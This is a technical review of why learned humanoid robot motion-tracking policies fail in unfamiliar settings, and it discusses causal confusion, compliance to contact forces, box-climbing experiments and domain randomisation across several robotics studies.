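*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a test on a real robot in which the background acted as such a substitute. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf in one of two ways, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background usually appeared with the horizontal pull. Against a white background, the policy succeeded in 44 per cent of trials because it often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and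 rebalanced the data, it succeeded in 84 per cent.

Much of the theory of such mistakes comes from behavioural cloning, in which a policy learns to predict an expert's recorded actions without trying out its own. The standard example, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), is a car with a brake light on its dashboard. In the recordings the light is on whenever the driver is braking, so a policy can predict most braking from the light and ignore pedestrians. On the road the light comes on only after the policy itself brakes, so a policy that relies on the light never starts braking. The paper calls this mistake causal misidentification. Formally, the previous state and action, Z = [Xₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁], influence both the current observation and the expert's current action, so parts of the observation predict the action well without causing it. Once the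 policy chooses the actions, Z changes and the correlation no longer holds.

More information can make a policy worse. In the Atari game Pong, de Haan and colleagues printed the previous action on the screen as a small number. The cloned policy then predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings more accurately but scored lower in the game. They also reprint Wang and colleagues' results from a driving simulator. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the driver's actions better than one without them, but it covered about half the distance and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, but the number of human interventions also more than doubled.

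In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) trace many of these cases to one shortcut, repeating the previous action. They expect policies to learn it when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can recover the last action from its inputs. For example, if a 500-step recording shows a driver waiting at a red light and then setting off, the action changes only once. A policy that always repeats the last action is right 499 times but never sets off. In six simulated control tasks, they tested how well the previous nine actions predicted the next one. For the humanoid, the cloned policy's actions were much easier to predict (error 0.018) than the expert's (0.693). Some cloned runners never started moving.

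BeyondMimic's policy also receives its previous action, and a dance changes little from one step to the next, so both conditions for the copying problem hold. But copying the last action is a poor explanation for a tracking policy that ignores a table, because the policy learns by reinforcement. It is trained on the results of its own actions in the simulator, and a policy that stood still would fail to follow the clip and lose reward. De Haan and colleagues use the same principle to correct copying by running candidate policies that rely on different inputs and keeping those that earn the most reward. However, reinforcement does not break a correlation that holds throughout the simulator, such as the one between each vaulting clip and its box. The copying problem could also return when engineers train another network to imitate a finished tracking policy, as Liao and colleagues do for BeyondMimic's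 planning stage.

Withholding the suspect input does not always solve the problem. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone's policy copied its last velocity command, and when the researchers withheld the command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead. Breaking the correlation is more reliable. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the starting state to find out which inputs accompany the expert's actions without causing them. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) pairs instructions with visual cues that never appeared with them in training, and counts how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue. The equivalent for the vaulting robot is to play one clip with the box from another.

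### Unfamiliar rooms as hidden information

Even a policy with the right inputs and varied training will encounter rooms it has never practised in. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that the policy lacks information about such a room even if its sensors capture everything. Their example is a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, the map still shows where the otters are, but the robot may misread it. If it reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would work better.

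In formal terms, the data D seen in training are compatible with many possible worlds M, and the policy does not know which of them it is in. If the prior beliefs about these worlds are right, the reward to expect in use is

J(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

that is, the policy's reward in each world, averaged over the worlds that remain possible. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the policy cannot observe the full state, and "epistemic" means that the gap lies in what training has revealed, not in the sensors. They prove that the best policy may take actions that are not the best in any of the possible worlds. Standing still between two possible tables is an action of this kind. They also show that the best policy generally needs memory, because the results of its earlier actions are evidence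 about which world it is in.

A guessing game shows why ordinary training does not produce a policy that responds to its surroundings. The policy must name an image, and it loses 1 point for each wrong guess until it gets the name right. It should try the most likely name first, then the next most likely. But standard training teaches the policy to name every training image correctly on the first attempt, so it gets no practice at guessing again after a mistake. When it misjudges a new image, it keeps giving the same wrong answer.

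Ghosh and colleagues reduced the problem by training four linked policies on different samples of levels and penalising disagreement between them. With 200 training levels, their method beat the standard one on unseen levels in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard policy's score on unseen levels fell during training to below that of the random policy it started from. These results support the theory, but they don't show how large the effect is in a humanoid, because the games have only 15 possible actions and no bystanders who could be hurt.

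### When the arm meets the table

A blocked arm resembles the repeated wrong guess, because the joint controller pushes harder as the reference motion moves on without the arm. Suppose that the clip swings the arm at 2 radians per second, that a table stops it at a point 0.4 metres from the joint, and that the policy's target angles simply follow the clip. With the stiffness kp at 40 newton-metres per radian, as in the earlier example of the elbow, the force grows as follows:

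| Time after contact | Gap | Torque | Force on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.1 rad | 4 Nm | 10 N |
| 0.25 s | 0.5 rad | 20 Nm | 50 N |
| 0.50 s | 1.0 rad | 40 Nm | 100 N |

These figures leave out the initial impact. The force grows until the motor reaches its limit, the clip swings the arm back, or something gives way.

A trained policy may push harder than this, because it was trained to correct any departure from the clip. It can also make these corrections forcefully. BeyondMimic scales the actions so that one unit of the network's output changes a joint's torque by a quarter of the motor's maximum, and it does not limit the targets to the joint's range.

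*SoftMimic* (Margolis, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this stiffness in simulation by pulling on the hands of a standing G1. A policy trained only to track its clip resisted with about 500 to 550 newtons per metre of displacement. The arm in the table above corresponds to 40 / 0.4², or 250 newtons per metre. The comparison is rough, because the robots' joint settings differ and the whole body affects the measured stiffness. At that stiffness, a hand held 20 centimetres from its target would press with at least 100 newtons, compared with 50 for the arm in the table. *SoftMimic* also warns against relying on a low kp to make a robot soft, since the policy can compensate by setting its targets further away. It says the reward and the training data matter most.

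### What a blind robot can feel

A robot without cameras can still detect the table through its joint sensors, but only after touching it. If the motor is pushing and the joint does not accelerate as expected, something outside the body must be pushing back. Margolis and colleagues give their policy the last three steps of joint readings and actions, from which it can infer the force on a hand. They also trained a separate estimator to infer this force, and its average error was about 4 newtons.

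The policy still has to learn what to do with this information. SoftMimic's reward asks the hand to behave like a spring around the recorded motion:

hand target = reference position + F / K

where F is the outside force and K is a stiffness that the user chooses. At 100 newtons per metre, a force of 20 newtons should move the hand by 20 centimetres. Margolis and colleagues compute in advance how the rest of the body should adjust to such a displacement, and reward the policy for matching that adjusted pose instead of the original clip.

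Their comparison separates the effect of the reward from that of the experience. The stiff policy was trained with the same outside forces, but its reward measured only closeness to the clip, and it learned to resist those forces. Later work supports this finding. *CompliantBot* (2026) also concludes that exposure to forces is not enough to make a policy yield. In *GentleHumanoid* (2025), a tracking policy trained with pushes of up to 30 newtons remained too stiff in a hugging motion, as did one trained without pushes. *Compliant GMT* (2026) leaves a finished tracking policy unchanged and adds a component that shifts the reference motion in response to recent joint readings.

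With the right reward, a policy that cannot see can still adapt to some changes through touch. Margolis and colleagues tested a robot raising its arm beside a wall, one clipping the corner of a table as it walked past, and one reaching for a misplaced box. They report that the compliant policy applied "nearly half the force" of the stiff one. From a single clip of a person lifting a box 20 centimetres wide, the real robot also learned to pick up wider boxes with a gentle squeeze, though its simulated training included no boxes. However, the compliant policy copied the motion less exactly when nothing was in the way. On a long dance, the average position error of the tracked body parts rose from 3.0 to 6.1 centimetres.

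Touch cannot detect a table before the robot reaches it, and it reveals little about what the robot has hit. A force of 20 newtons on the hand could come from furniture or from a child's face. SoftMimic's training applied forces only to the hands, so there is no assurance that the robot will also yield when something presses on a knee or a shoulder. The compliant arm also keeps following the recorded motion, so it presses on the table more gently than a stiff arm would but does not plan a way around it.

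In a fast movement, most of the harm may occur before the policy can respond. At 50 actions a second, a foot moving at 5 metres per second travels 10 centimetres between actions. If the foot and lower leg act like a 3-kilogram mass, stopping them within that interval takes an average force of 750 newtons. These figures are illustrative, but changing how the policy responds to contact would hardly alter them, because the kick is over by the time the next action arrives. In the guessing game, the policy loses one point for a wrong first answer and can try again, but a robot that kicks a child does the harm on its first attempt. The policy can prevent that harm only with information that arrives before contact.

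## When the starting position changes: single-motion policies tested

A policy can receive an object's position and still fail to adapt to it. Wang, Mungai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework* with a G1 robot that had to get onto or off a box. They gave a tracking policy the box's position relative to the robot, then started the robot from positions that did not match the recorded motion. On one skill, the success rate fell from 98 per cent to 17 per cent.

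### The box tests

The team, from the RAI Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, trained a separate policy for each of three skills. In walk-jump, the robot walks up to a box and jumps onto it. In walk-climb, it walks up and climbs on, and in climb-down, it starts on top and gets down. Each policy had a single reference motion, taken from one phone video of a person. The team used software to reconstruct the person's movement and the box from the video, then retargeted the movement to fit the G1. For the two walking skills, they also used a mirror image of the clip.

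A normal start matches the clip. For the walking skills, the shifted starts moved the robot up to 2 metres forward or back and up to 1 metre to either side, and turned it by up to 45 degrees. The shifts for climb-down had to be smaller because the robot starts on the box. They moved it up to 30 centimetres back, 10 centimetres forward or 20 centimetres to either side, and turned it by up to 30 degrees.

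The researchers ran a thousand simulated trials for each task. For the walking skills, a trial succeeded if the robot finished standing stably on the box, with its base within 10 centimetres of the target height and within 20 centimetres of the box's centre. The box extends 40 centimetres from its centre to its edge, so a robot balancing on the edge failed. The criterion covers only the final position, so a robot that hit its shin on the way up could still pass.

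Wang and colleagues adapted their tracker from the system in *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026), which was built at the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics. The policy receives the robot's joint readings, tilt, turning speed and previous action, and the next frame of the reference. As in RobotDancing, it outputs a correction to the recorded joint angles. Wang and colleagues also gave it the box's position and heading relative to the robot. Several people, including Wang, worked on both papers, which makes it less likely that the comparison used a badly built tracker.

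When the starting position was shifted from normal, the tracker's success rate fell from 98 to 17 per cent in the walk-jump trials and from 92 to 57 per cent in the walk-climb trials. It stayed at 90 per cent in the climb-down trials.

The climb-down rate probably held up because the test barely went beyond the starting positions used in the policy's training. The appendix to the paper's February 2026 version lists the random offsets the team used to train its own policies. These reached 20 centimetres and 34 degrees for climb-down, which covers most of the test range, and 40 centimetres and 46 degrees for the walking skills. If the shifted starts were spread evenly over the 4-by-2-metre test area, only about 8 per cent would lie within 40 centimetres of the normal start in both directions. The tracker's results are consistent with this explanation if it was trained with similar offsets.

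### Jumping backwards to rejoin the clip

Wang and colleagues often saw the tracker fail when the robot started too close to the box or was otherwise ahead of the clip. The robot abruptly jumped backwards to return to the recorded path and became unstable.

Suppose the performer walks towards the box at half a metre per second and the robot starts 1 metre too far forward. The robot is standing where the performer will be two seconds later. A person would wait two seconds or skip that part of the routine. The tracker can't skip it because the clip runs at a fixed rate. If the tracker waits, it loses reward because the legs in the reference are walking.

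The reward also encourages the robot to return to the path quickly. ZEST uses exponential terms like BeyondMimic's, but multiplies the error by an extra factor, κ. For example, if κ is 1 and σ is 0.4 metres, the value Wang and colleagues use for base position in their own imitation reward, the term is 0.78 at an error of 20 centimetres, 0.37 at 40 centimetres and 0.002 at 1 metre. A robot that is a metre off the path therefore receives almost no reward from this term until it is nearly back, and the sooner it returns, the more it receives over the rest of the clip.

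Random starts along the clip and early termination keep the robot close to the reference in training, so the policy is rarely trained on states a metre ahead of it. The robot probably jumps backward because the policy applies a correction that works over 10 or 20 centimetres to a distance too large for the robot to keep its balance.

Sleiman and colleagues had found similar limits on a real G1, using policies that received no information about the box's position. The robot climbed up and down five times in a row without failing when it started close to the normal position. It also succeeded in every trial within the training range of 10 centimetres forward or back and 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of turn. Beyond that range, it succeeded only some of the time. Changes in the box's height caused less trouble. Although training had covered only heights of 70 to 80 centimetres, the robot climbed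 onto a 55-centimetre box and climbed down from boxes of 55 and 95 centimetres. The robot can probably adjust to the height by feel once it is touching the box, but it may never make the contact it needs if it starts in the wrong place.

### The reference as a training signal

During training, a tracking policy is rewarded for how closely the robot matches a reference motion. The policy also receives the reference as a command at every step, and continues to follow it on the real robot. Wang and colleagues keep the reference in the reward but don't give it to the policy as a command.

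Their policy receives the robot's tilt, the turning speed of its torso, its joint angles and speeds, and its previous action. The only other input is a goal, which gives the forward and sideways distances to the target and the direction the robot should face on arrival. The target is the centre of the box's top for the walking skills, and a point on the floor 90 centimetres in front of the box's centre for climb-down. The policy receives neither a phase nor any frame of the clip. It outputs corrections to a fixed default posture rather than to the recorded angles, so nothing in the controller pulls the robot towards a particular moment of the clip.

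Without a clock, a robot that starts closer to the box is no longer ahead of schedule. If it stands a metre from the target, it gets the same goal input as it did in training when the clip had brought it to that distance, so it can continue from there.

The policy trains on a mixture of two tasks. In the imitation task, each trial starts near a pose from the clip, the goal also comes from the clip, and the reward measures how closely the robot's position, velocity and joint angles match the recording. In the goal task, the start and goal are random, and the reward does not depend on the clip. The robot loses reward for being far from the goal or facing the wrong way, and gets a bonus for arriving. Both tasks also penalise jerky actions, excessive torque and slipping feet, and give a fixed reward for every step in which the robot stays up.

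Nothing in the policy's input distinguishes the two tasks. Only the critic receives a number that identifies the task. The policy therefore responds the same way in either task when the robot's situation and goal are similar, so it can use movements learned from the clip to reach a random goal.

A curriculum, which is a schedule that makes training harder as the policy improves, controls the mixture. Let λ measure how well the policy currently reproduces the clip, from 0 for poorly to 1 for well. The probability of choosing the imitation task is

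p = (1 − λ) × 1.0 + λ × 0.5

Training therefore begins with imitation alone. When λ reaches 0.5, a quarter of the trials are goal trials, and when it reaches 1, half are. Early in training, the simulator also pushes and turns the robot's base towards its recorded position. This help is proportional to 1 − λ, so it ends when λ reaches 1.

The table gives the success rates from normal and shifted starts. The last three rows give the rates when the researchers left out one part of the method.

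| Policy | Walk-jump | Walk-climb | Climb-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker with box position | 0.98 → 0.17 | 0.92 → 0.57 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning without a reference | 1.00 → 0.54 | 1.00 → 0.53 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| Full method | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.98 |
| No goal task | 0.99 → 0.27 | 0.97 → 0.53 | 0.91 → 0.70 |
| No imitation task | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
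| No gradual mixing | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.96 → 0.69 |

The policy trained without the goal task shows the effect of removing the reference motion alone. Like the full method, it receives a goal and no reference, but it practises only near the recorded clip. From shifted starts, it did somewhat better than the tracker on walk-jump (0.27 against 0.17), slightly worse on walk-climb (0.53 against 0.57) and clearly worse on climb-down (0.70 against 0.90). Adding the goal task raised these rates to 0.62, 0.76 and 0.98. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising with varied starts and goals, not from removing the reference. Comparisons with the tracker are less exact because it differs from the other policies in other ways, such as adding its output to the recorded angles.

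The imitation task was necessary for the walking skills. Without it, the robot rushed towards the goal but never got onto the box. When the researchers mixed both tasks from the start, the policy learned to walk but not to jump or climb.

These results also show that closeness to the clip is a poor measure of success. On shifted walk-jump trials, the tracker's joint-angle error was about a third lower than the full method's, but the tracker got onto the box far less often.

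With a thousand trials, the standard error of each rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, so chance in the choice of starting positions does not explain the larger gaps. However, the paper's tables don't show how much scores vary between training runs, and a second run of the same method might score differently. That uncertainty matters more for a small gap, such as 0.54 against 0.62, than for a large one, such as 0.17 against 0.62.

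### Why the reference is not the only cause

A policy trained with no reference motion, only a carefully designed task reward, also did much worse from shifted starts. Its success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.54 on walk-jump and from 1.00 to 0.53 on walk-climb. It received the same motion-capture data about the box. It had no recorded path to rejoin, so it must have failed for some other reason.

Wang and colleagues blame this policy's haste. It often finished a walking task in about 2 seconds, compared with 10 in the clip, and leapt off a box about 50 centimetres high instead of climbing down. A robot that moves so aggressively is less able to correct itself when its approach changes. Some of the shifted starts are also hard for any policy. The front edge of the box is at 2.3 metres in the paper's plot of starting positions. If that distance is measured from the normal start, a robot moved 2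 metres forward and 1 metre sideways begins 30 centimetres short of the box and 60 centimetres outside its side edge, perhaps facing away from it. It has to turn and make room before it can jump. Even the full method failed in 38 per cent of the shifted walk-jump trials and 24 per cent of the shifted walk-climb trials.

The tracker did much worse than the policy without a reference only on walk-jump, where it succeeded in 17 per cent of trials and the policy without a reference succeeded in 54 per cent. On walk-climb, the tracker did slightly better, and on climb-down the two were almost equal. Following a clip may do the most harm in a jump because the robot has to take off at the right distance from the box, whereas a climbing robot can lean on the box and correct its position. The study does not test this explanation, but its results do show that removing the reference is not enough to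 make a policy adaptable.

### What the hardware tests add

The full method's policies also worked on a real G1, where they adapted to different starting positions. In walk-climb, the robot led with its left or right leg depending on how it reached the box. In walk-jump, it walked first if the box was far away and jumped immediately if it was close. In climb-down, it sometimes pushed against the box several times with one foot, shifting its weight forward before it stepped down. The researchers also chained the skills on the real robot, using hand-written rules to choose each goal. They give a few examples of these tests but no success rates, so the evidence on how often the robot succeeds comes from simulation.

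The real robot got its position from an external motion-capture system. A restaurant has no such system, so a robot there would have to locate the box with its own sensors, such as a depth camera, to correct for a shifted start. Wang and colleagues demonstrate an extension in which one policy performs several skills and receives a height map, but they show only example movements.

The goal input also describes very little of the scene. It gives the policy a point to reach and a direction to face, but not the size or height of the box or what lies between the robot and the target. The policy can adapt if someone moves the box and the goal moves with it. But if a child steps in front of the box, the child does not affect the policy's input until the robot touches them, so the robot keeps moving toward the goal. The policy has learned to reach a target from different places, which is only part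 of what it would need to respond to changes in its surroundings.

### Rewarding style instead of timing

Another way to loosen the reference is to stop comparing the robot with a particular frame. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, did this for simulated characters with adversarial motion priors. Their method trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the character's movements from those in a set of motion clips. The discriminator receives two consecutive states of the body and estimates whether they come from the clips. The policy earns a style reward when its movements resemble the recorded ones closely enough to pass as recordings, and a separate task reward for reaching its goal:

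reward = w₁ × task + w₂ × style

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance between them. The discriminator continues to train as the policy improves, so the policy has to imitate finer details to keep earning the style reward.

The discriminator receives no phase, so a natural step towards the box earns the same style reward whether it comes two seconds early or two seconds late. A robot that starts ahead of the performer doesn't have to get back in time with the recording. The policy can also combine movements from several clips. On an obstacle course, for example, the task reward might count only forward progress, while the clips show running, jumping and rolling, and the policy learns when to use each. A tracker with a large motion library usually needs a separate planner to choose which clip to follow, and the planner's mistakes limit the character's performance.

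This freedom makes training less reliable. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training can be "notoriously unstable", because each network learns from the other while both are changing, and they made several design changes to stabilise it. Wang and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for jumping and climbing, where a small change in the timing of a contact can completely change what happens next. A movement may then resemble the recordings statistically and still fail physically, and the style and task rewards may conflict. These objections are reasonable, but the box tests did not include an adversarial method, so they cannot show whether one would have done better or worse than 0.62 and 0.76 from the shifted starts.

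As with a tracking reward, avoiding furniture or people still depends on the task reward and the policy's inputs.

### Changing the reference itself

Engineers can also keep the tracker and change the motion that it follows. *Heracles* (2026), by a team at X-Humanoid, adds a generative model between the original reference and the tracking policy. The model receives the robot's current state p and the reference m, and produces a short sequence of new poses:

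τ = f(p, m)

The tracker follows τ instead of the reference motion m. Every few steps, the model updates τ by predicting how the body should move from its current state, so each new sequence starts from the robot's actual pose. When the robot is close to the reference, τ is almost the same as m. After a hard push, τ becomes a recovery movement that leads back to the reference over several steps.

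*Heracles* is motivated by a failure like the one at the box. A pure tracker far from its reference tries to reduce the error immediately, even when the motion it needs is physically impossible, and then falls. A generated path would let the robot return gradually. But the state p is proprioceptive, so a robot standing in the right pose a metre too close to a box might appear undisturbed, and the model would pass the original motion through unchanged. The method is designed for pushes and falls. To adapt a motion to a moved box, it would also need the box's position.

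*RedirectMimic* (Wang and Shi, 2026) took a tracker trained on 7,509 clips and retrained it in simulation to replace certain arm movements of a G1 robot. The policy still receives the original reference motion, but its reward compares the robot with an edited version. One rule replaced overhead reaches, in which the wrist rises more than 20 centimetres above the shoulder, with a lowered, bent arm. The other did the same for outward arm movements faster than 1.5 metres per second.

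Before retraining, the robot raised its arm overhead in 74 per cent of the test runs in which the command included that reach. After training on the edited reference, it did so in 2.7 per cent. In 94 per cent of the runs, it avoided the reach, stayed upright and kept the rest of its body within 10 centimetres of the original motion. The policy learned to depart from its command in this way because the reward favoured a specific alternative.

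Removing the reward for copying the recorded arm motion worked much less well, leaving the reach in 59 per cent of runs. Rewarding the arm for moving away from the recording left the reach in 33 per cent. Wang and Shi explain that without a replacement motion to copy, the remaining reward terms still favour a motion close to the original. The three methods differed less on fast outward movements, which all of them reduced from 10.5 per cent of runs before retraining to between 2.0 and 2.3 per cent.

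Feeding the edited reference to the original tracker suppressed the unwanted movements at least as well as retraining did. They occurred in 0.3 per cent of the overhead runs and in none of the fast ones. Engineers who know in advance that a dance contains a dangerous swing can therefore edit the clip. Retraining is useful when the controller must keep receiving the original motion, for example from a person steering the robot with their own movements. Both methods fix the rule beforehand, so the robot lowers its arm whether or not anybody is within reach.

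## What more motions and randomised physics add

To make a tracking policy more dependable, engineers usually randomise the simulator's physics, add more recorded motions, or both. Either change can help the robot keep its balance and follow its reference motion. But the simulated room is still empty, so the policy gets no practice at avoiding a table or a person.

### Training on many versions of the physics

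Domain randomisation trains one policy in many slightly different simulators. Let ξ be a list of physical quantities, such as the friction of the floor, and let p be the distribution from which the training program draws a new ξ for each trial. Training then searches for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

where R(π, ξ) is the total discounted reward that π earns on average under physics ξ. The policy does not receive ξ, so it has to do well across the whole range. Engineers never know the real robot's friction and mass distribution exactly, but if the true values lie inside the range, the policy has practised with something close to them.

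Randomising the simulation became known through computer vision. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random colours, textures and lighting. With enough variety in training, the network could handle a real photograph as one more variation. Roboticists then applied the idea to physics, varying masses, friction and motor delays.

For BeyondMimic, Liao and colleagues vary the friction of the ground, the zero position of each joint (to imitate calibration errors) and the torso's centre of mass, and they disturb the robot with random pushes. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, give the ranges for a similar list, which they used to train policies for the G1:

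| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Friction coefficient between foot and ground | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Shift of the torso's centre of mass | up to 2.5 cm forward or back, 5 cm in other directions |
| Error in joint-angle readings | up to 0.01 rad (0.6 degrees) |
| Error in joint-speed readings | up to 1.5 rad/s |
| Pushes, every 1 to 3 seconds | up to 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction |

Every entry concerns the robot's body, its sensors or the floor under its feet, except the pushes, which aren't caused by any object in the surroundings. Xie and colleagues also randomise the physics for their kung fu policies, but they still list the lack of terrain perception and obstacle avoidance as a limitation.

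Wider ranges are not always better. Suppose a dance contains a fast sidestep that needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.6. The step earns a reward of 1 on floors with enough grip and 0 on floors where the robot slips. A slower step earns 0.8 on every floor. If friction varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.2, the fast step works on 86 per cent of floors and earns more on average. If the range starts at 0.3, the fast step works on only 67 per cent, so training favours the slower step, even if the real floor has a coefficient of 0.9.

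Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) warn in *ASAP* that domain randomisation can make policies too conservative for agile movements. Liao and colleagues attribute part of BeyondMimic's success on the real robot to accurate modelling with only a few targeted randomisations.

### Correcting the simulator from robot data

The difference between simulated and real physics is called the simulation-to-reality gap. After each action, the robot's simulated state differs slightly from the state it would reach in reality, and these errors accumulate. Gao and colleagues measured this effect using two simulators, one of which stood in for reality. When they replayed actions recorded in one simulator in the other, the body parts were about 2 centimetres from their recorded positions after a quarter of a second and 8 centimetres after a second.

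Instead of training for a wide range of possible physics, ASAP corrects the simulator. The researchers first train ordinary tracking policies and run them on the real robot, while a motion-capture system records its states and actions. They then start the simulator from a recorded state, apply the recorded action and compare the result with what the real robot did next. A second network δ learns to adjust the action so that the two agree:

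f_sim(s, a + δ(s, a)) ≈ f_real(s, a)

If the real leg motors are weaker than the simulated ones, for example, the network learns to reduce the leg actions, and the simulated robot then fails at the same jump as the real one. The researchers freeze this network and continue training the tracking policy in the simulator with it, so the policy has to find a jump that works with weaker legs. The real robot runs only the retrained policy, because its physics already has the effect that δ imitates.

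Collecting the data overheated the motors and broke two G1 robots. Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded clips, so the team used 100 clips to correct only the four ankle joints. The ankles were a sensible choice because the G1 drives them through a linkage that simulators model poorly. On the real robot, the average position error in a kick fell from 61 to 50 millimetres. In a basketball player's celebration, which was not used to train the correction, it fell from 159 to 112 millimetres.

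Liao and colleagues criticise ASAP for needing a separate correction for each motion, which they say tends to overfit "the exact short motion". A correction learned from other motions reduced the error on the celebration by 30 per cent, which is evidence against this, but the celebration is only one unseen motion, performed by the same type of robot in the same laboratory programme. The criticism applies better to the final policy, which is still trained to copy one clip. Liao and colleagues also had their robot perform another of ASAP's motions, a footballer's celebration, five times in a row without a learned correction, so careful modelling may make the correction unnecessary for some motions.

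The correction δ makes the simulation of the robot's body more accurate, but it does not model the room, because it depends only on the robot's state and action. If a table had blocked the arm during the recordings, the network could have reproduced the effect only by weakening the simulated arm whenever it was in that pose, wherever the robot stood. The retrained policy would then have learned to push harder at that point in the motion.

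### Feeling the ground through the legs

A policy can partly make up for unknown physics by estimating it as the robot moves. Blind walking policies, which have no camera or laser scanner, do this from a short history of joint readings and actions. If a foot comes down at half a metre per second and the ground is 5 centimetres lower than usual, the foot lands a tenth of a second late, or five policy steps. During those steps, the joint readings show the leg still extending without resistance, and the policy can respond by bending the other knee. A foot that stops early indicates a raised edge, and one that slides indicates low friction.

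Training often teaches this skill in two stages. A teacher policy first learns to walk with privileged information, such as the exact shape and friction of the ground. A student policy then learns to match the teacher's actions from recent joint readings alone, so it has to infer what it can about the ground from those readings. The student can then step cautiously at first and speed up once the readings show that the floor has enough grip, rather than settle on the single best compromise as in the sidestep example.

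Amadio and Mingo Hoffman tested their standard policy on a soft mattress, a surface that was not in its training. The policy receives the last ten steps of its readings and commands, or 0.2 seconds. With both feet planted, the robot kept its balance while squatting and making movements like those used to handle objects. The researchers say that walking steadily on the mattress would still need dedicated training. They tested no other policy there and don't report the number of trials, so the test shows that some adaptation is possible but not how much of it comes from the ten-step history.

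As with the blocked arm, the robot gets the information only after contact, or after an expected contact fails to occur. That delay is acceptable for the ground, because a walking robot has to touch it anyway and can usually recover from misjudging a step by a few centimetres, but not for a spectator, whom the robot has no reason to touch.

### Why practising with pushes does not teach avoidance

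Random pushes during training don't prepare a policy for collisions with objects that stay in place. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman describe training in which the simulator changes the velocity of the robot's base at a random moment, then lets the robot move freely. The policy earns the most reward by regaining its balance and returning to the clip. If the robot had hit a table instead, returning to the clip would bring its arm straight back to the table.

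The two forces depend on different things:

push = F(t)
table = F(x − e)

The push depends only on the time t, so it hits the robot wherever it stands. The table's force depends on the position x of the hand relative to the table's edge e. This force is zero until the hand touches the table, and it lasts as long as the arm keeps pressing. Because the policy can't avoid the push by moving, training teaches it only to recover. The policy can avoid the table's force by keeping the hand away, but that requires information about e.

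Practising with short pushes also gives the policy little experience of a sustained force. A G1 weighs about 35 kilograms, so changing its velocity by 0.5 metres per second takes an impulse of 17.5 newton-seconds. A table that holds back an arm with a force of 80 newtons delivers the same impulse in 0.22 seconds and continues to push.

Applying longer forces during training does not solve the problem if the reward stays the same. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained one policy with forces of up to 20 newtons on the hands, lasting between half a second and two seconds, and another without them. They hung weights on the real robot's hand while each policy held the arm in a fixed pose. With 4 kilograms, the elbow moved 15.5 degrees under the policy trained without hand forces and 6.6 degrees under the policy trained with them, which also held 6 kilograms.

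This is useful for carrying things, which the test was meant to measure, but it is a drawback for a person in the arm's way, because the same force moves the arm less than half as far. The researchers ran the test only once per policy, though the result agrees with the earlier finding from SoftMimic that a tracking policy trained with outside forces learns to resist them. *Compliant GMT* also criticises trackers trained on large motion collections for being stiff, and says the stiffness leads to unsafe behaviour when something disturbs the robot.

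### One policy for thousands of motions

The policies in the box tests each learned a single movement, whereas a general motion tracker learns from thousands of clips and can follow new ones without further training. Its policy receives a description of the motion itself, such as the joint angles and speeds for the current frame or for several frames ahead, because a phase number such as "40 per cent of the way through" means something different in every clip. As before, the reward measures how closely the robot follows the motion.

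The method improves with scale. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a tracker for the G1 on 611 hours of retargeted motion, using 128 graphics processors for a week. They tested it on 7,016 clips of types of movement absent from training. The largest network, with 42 million weights, completed 99.6 per cent of them, compared with 98.0 per cent for one with 1.2 million. In a different simulator, SONIC completed 98.5 per cent and a version of BeyondMimic retrained for multiple motions completed 82.0. That difference mostly reflects the training data, since BeyondMimic learned from a far smaller collection. On the real robot, SONIC completed 123 of 124 motions, with one attempt at each.

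These results are strong evidence that a tracker can generalise to new motions, but not that it can generalise to new surroundings. SONIC's policy receives the reference motion and ten steps of body readings, but no information about the scene. Before training, the researchers removed clips of motions such as stair climbing and sitting, which the robot could not perform in their set-up. In their main tests, a trial failed if the height of the robot's base, hands or feet differed from the reference by more than 25 centimetres. A trial could therefore succeed even if the robot drifted 2 metres towards the audience or swept glasses off a table, as long as those heights stayed within the limit.

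Amadio and Mingo Hoffman tested which design choices matter in such trackers. They trained policies on 11,151 motions, changing one choice at a time, and tested each policy on 1,024 other motions in simulation. None of the policies fell. The table shows the percentage effect of four changes on the average errors. The first number in each cell is for position and the second for orientation, except in the last column, where they are for joint angles and joint speeds.

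| Change to the standard policy | Base | Body parts | Joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference joint speeds | +7, +14 | +9, +9 | +8, +15 |
| No history | +38, +50 | +10, +11 | +10, +17 |
| 20 steps of history instead of 10 | −6, −7 | +1, +4 | +4, +4 |
| Training with a privileged teacher | −8, +8 | 0, −8 | −6, −3 |

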